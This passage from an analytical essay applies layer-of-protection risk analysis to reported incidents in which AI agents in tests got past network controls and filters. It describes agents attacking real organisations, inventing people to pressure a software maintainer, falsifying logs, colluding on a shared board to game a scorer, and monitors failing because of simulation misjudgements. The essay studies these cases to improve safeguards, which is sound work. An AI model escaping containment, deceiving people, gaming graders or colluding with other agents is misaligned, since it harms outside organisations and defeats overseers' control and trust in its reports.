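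| AISI's test | Internet access open by choice | Classifiers off by choice; general security monitoring raised the alarm after three days |
| OpenAI's training run in September | Present, but an agent got past a filter | OpenAI stopped the run |

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI don't describe any numerical limit on the chance that an agent would attack an outside system. AISI came closest to setting a risk budget when it judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, but it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

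### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives enough detail to compare the test with a risk budget. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

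Suppose the budget allowed an action like this in 1 run in 10,000. The test rate was

(10 / 122) / (1 / 10,000) ≈ 820

times too high, so the remaining layers would have to stop all but about 1 in 820 such runs. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of overreaching actions in Anthropic's first test. If it also missed 17% of these runs, about 1.4% of all runs would still go wrong, roughly 140 times the budget.

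The figure of 820 depends heavily on which models AISI included. Nine of the 10 runs came from Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The other five models had no such runs out of 44. With the same budget, the other layers could miss at most 1 in 2,100 such runs by Mythos 5 and 1 in 290 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 8% figure is also not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in general, because AISI had opened the internet connection, switched off the classifiers and given no instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it.

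The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A standard 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 122 is about 4% to 15%, but it assumes independence, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That is almost 2,000 times lower than AISI's figure, but the two rates measure different things, because Anthropic counted only break-ins and included every run in which a model might have been able to get online. Anthropic's rate would have met a budget of 1 in 10,000 runs, which allows 14 such runs in 141,006, yet its models still broke into three organisations. Testing on this scale, like frequent rocket launches, needs a limit on the total as well as the rate.

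### How one setup error can defeat several layers

An analyst might have counted three protections in Anthropic's tests: the closed network, the prompt and the model's tendency not to attack real companies. A single configuration error weakened all three. It opened the network and made the prompt's statement that the models were offline false, and that false statement gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. In the beta-factor model, β would therefore be close to 1.

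The same assumption had justified leaving out other layers. Anthropic explains that running a model without its usual safeguards is safe only if the test environment contains it. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. The case therefore supports the objection, though mostly by showing that trust in one layer can discourage people from adding others.

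The common cause also extended across companies, because three competing developers relied on the same supplier, Irregular. A regulator that treated their test environments as independent would underestimate the chance of several failing at once. This would be so even if, as Irregular says, what happened was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and no issues remain open.

OpenAI's problem was a shared component, the package server, more than a single mistake. The server supplied software, but it also gave agents a way out of the network and a place to exchange messages and stolen passwords. Agents used several different flaws in it, so fixing one did not make it a reliable boundary.

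A monitor can also repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its three main incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it wrongly classed the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. This supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from Claude Code's classifier, although that classifier would have blocked only two of the three incidents.

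Agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in about 7% of them, agents had made the record show something other than what they had run. The cases it found were small trials. OpenAI's report says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two reports refer to different logs.

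### Agents that look for gaps

OpenAI's agents were back on the internet less than two days after OpenAI rebuilt the package server. Unlike petrol blocked at one valve, they had looked for another way out. The old route's failure rate would have been no guide to the risk after the repair, because nobody had measured the route the agents moved to.

The agents searched hardest when they were stuck. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible, but this group made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In layer-of-protection analysis, the analyst estimates the frequency of the initiating event once, as an input, but here it rose with task difficulty and the time allowed.

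Training had made the problem worse. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool to do it. It gained control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack.

Developers can therefore reduce the number of attacks on a boundary as well as strengthen it. They can remove impossible tasks, limit how long an agent keeps trying and stop rewarding it for going out of bounds. They can also give it better instructions. In preliminary experiments, when OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that come with Codex, their tendency to attack outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This takes little effort, but an operator would have to measure the effect again for each new model.

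The other cases are weaker evidence for the objection. Anthropic's models found an open connection and had no need to break out, and none of AISI's agents tried to escape the sandbox. But Mythos 5 was very persistent once it was online. To publish its package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to find money for a number, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require one.

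An internal Anthropic research model ended its attack when it realised that the target was real. But when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the run, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped by chance. Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems. It is still far too high for an operator to rely on the model's judgement as a layer of governance.

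Baheri and Wei's shield accounts for an agent that seeks out danger, but it covers only the results an engineer has listed. Installing a package would have looked harmless to an engineer writing that list, because nobody knew about the flaws in the server.

### What many agents did together

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and intended each to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, some only briefly.

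The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks. They believed an automatic scorer would check how they had reached each answer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success but would give the group useful information.

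A limit on each agent would not capture this risk. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

If 1,200 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting online and can't communicate, 1.2 of them get online on average. If the first to succeed tells the others, all 1,200 may follow. Testing agents one at a time would give the same 1 in 1,000 figure in both cases.

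Sharing also breaks a harmful task into parts that are harder to recognise. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords and posted them, and others used them later. A cumulative budget that several agents share, like Chen's reserve, could add up the risk of their actions. But to catch the danger early, the software would have to deduct from the budget when an agent posted a password on the board, before any agent had used it. A simpler protection is to give each agent its own copy of the package server, or at least a server where it can't leave anything for others to read.

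METR's findings have limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. They judged that the group of agents under test reached some milestones that single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have, but found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall. The agents under test never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

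Agents didn't need to act together to cause serious harm. Every agent in Anthropic's incidents worked alone, and one run of AISI's test accounted for most of the unsanctioned behaviour. Communication between agents made the Hugging Face attack much larger and faster, but controls that dealt only with groups of agents would have missed the other cases.

Großmann claims more broadly that individually safe AI systems need not add up to a safe society. The Hugging Face attack doesn't establish this, because the agents weren't individually safe. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. The two battery controllers that together overload a power line are a better example.

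The attack makes Großmann's concern more credible. One company owned all the agents and could shut them down, which is the easiest of the three situations that Reid and colleagues describe. Even there, the staff who handled incidents didn't at first understand why the messages between agents mattered. If agents from many companies organised themselves on a public network, no single operator would have all the messages or the power to stop every agent.

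### Whether the installation or the design failed

A defender of layered governance can reply that nobody had properly installed the layers. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. On this view, the remedy is to check the network settings and turn on the other protections.

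The developers' tests give this reply some support. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, and that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main incidents. However, the companies ran these tests after studying the attacks, and a monitor will usually do better on a known attack than on a new one.

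In a later assessment, Anthropic revised its account, concluding that the models were biased towards believing they were in a simulation and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also accepts that its claims about what the models believed, based on what they wrote, were too strong. This weakens the explanation that the setup simply misled them. It weakens the case for layers less, because a closed network should contain a model regardless of what the model believes. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

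The reply is much less convincing for OpenAI. Its boundary was in place, but agents got through it using flaws that nobody had known about. Monitoring raised an alert in June, but staff did not stop the run in response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. By the standard of the British fuel-storage guidance, an alert that doesn't lead to timely action does not count as a layer.

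OpenAI has since added a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. OpenAI also runs high-risk agents inside virtual machines, behind two separate sets of network controls, and is extending its monitoring to every task in which a model uses tools.

Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed and that the task has a solution. Prompts should tell the agent not to use the internet instead of claiming that there is none, because a configuration error can make that claim false. AISI will require a reason for granting internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

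Most of the developers' remedies are new layers or new rules for responding to alerts, which suggests that the earlier designs were incomplete. The remedies also address a problem specific to testing. Evaluators will still have to switch off some classifiers to measure a model's abilities, and they do this when they know least about what the model can do. A monitor that looks only for attempts to leave the test can stay on without distorting the measurement.

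The September incident came less than a month after OpenAI published its plan. An agent still got past a network control, although OpenAI was still introducing some of its changes. This time OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other tool use by its most capable models, which was a better response than in June, when staff let the agents continue. One case is too few to show how often the new layers will fail together.
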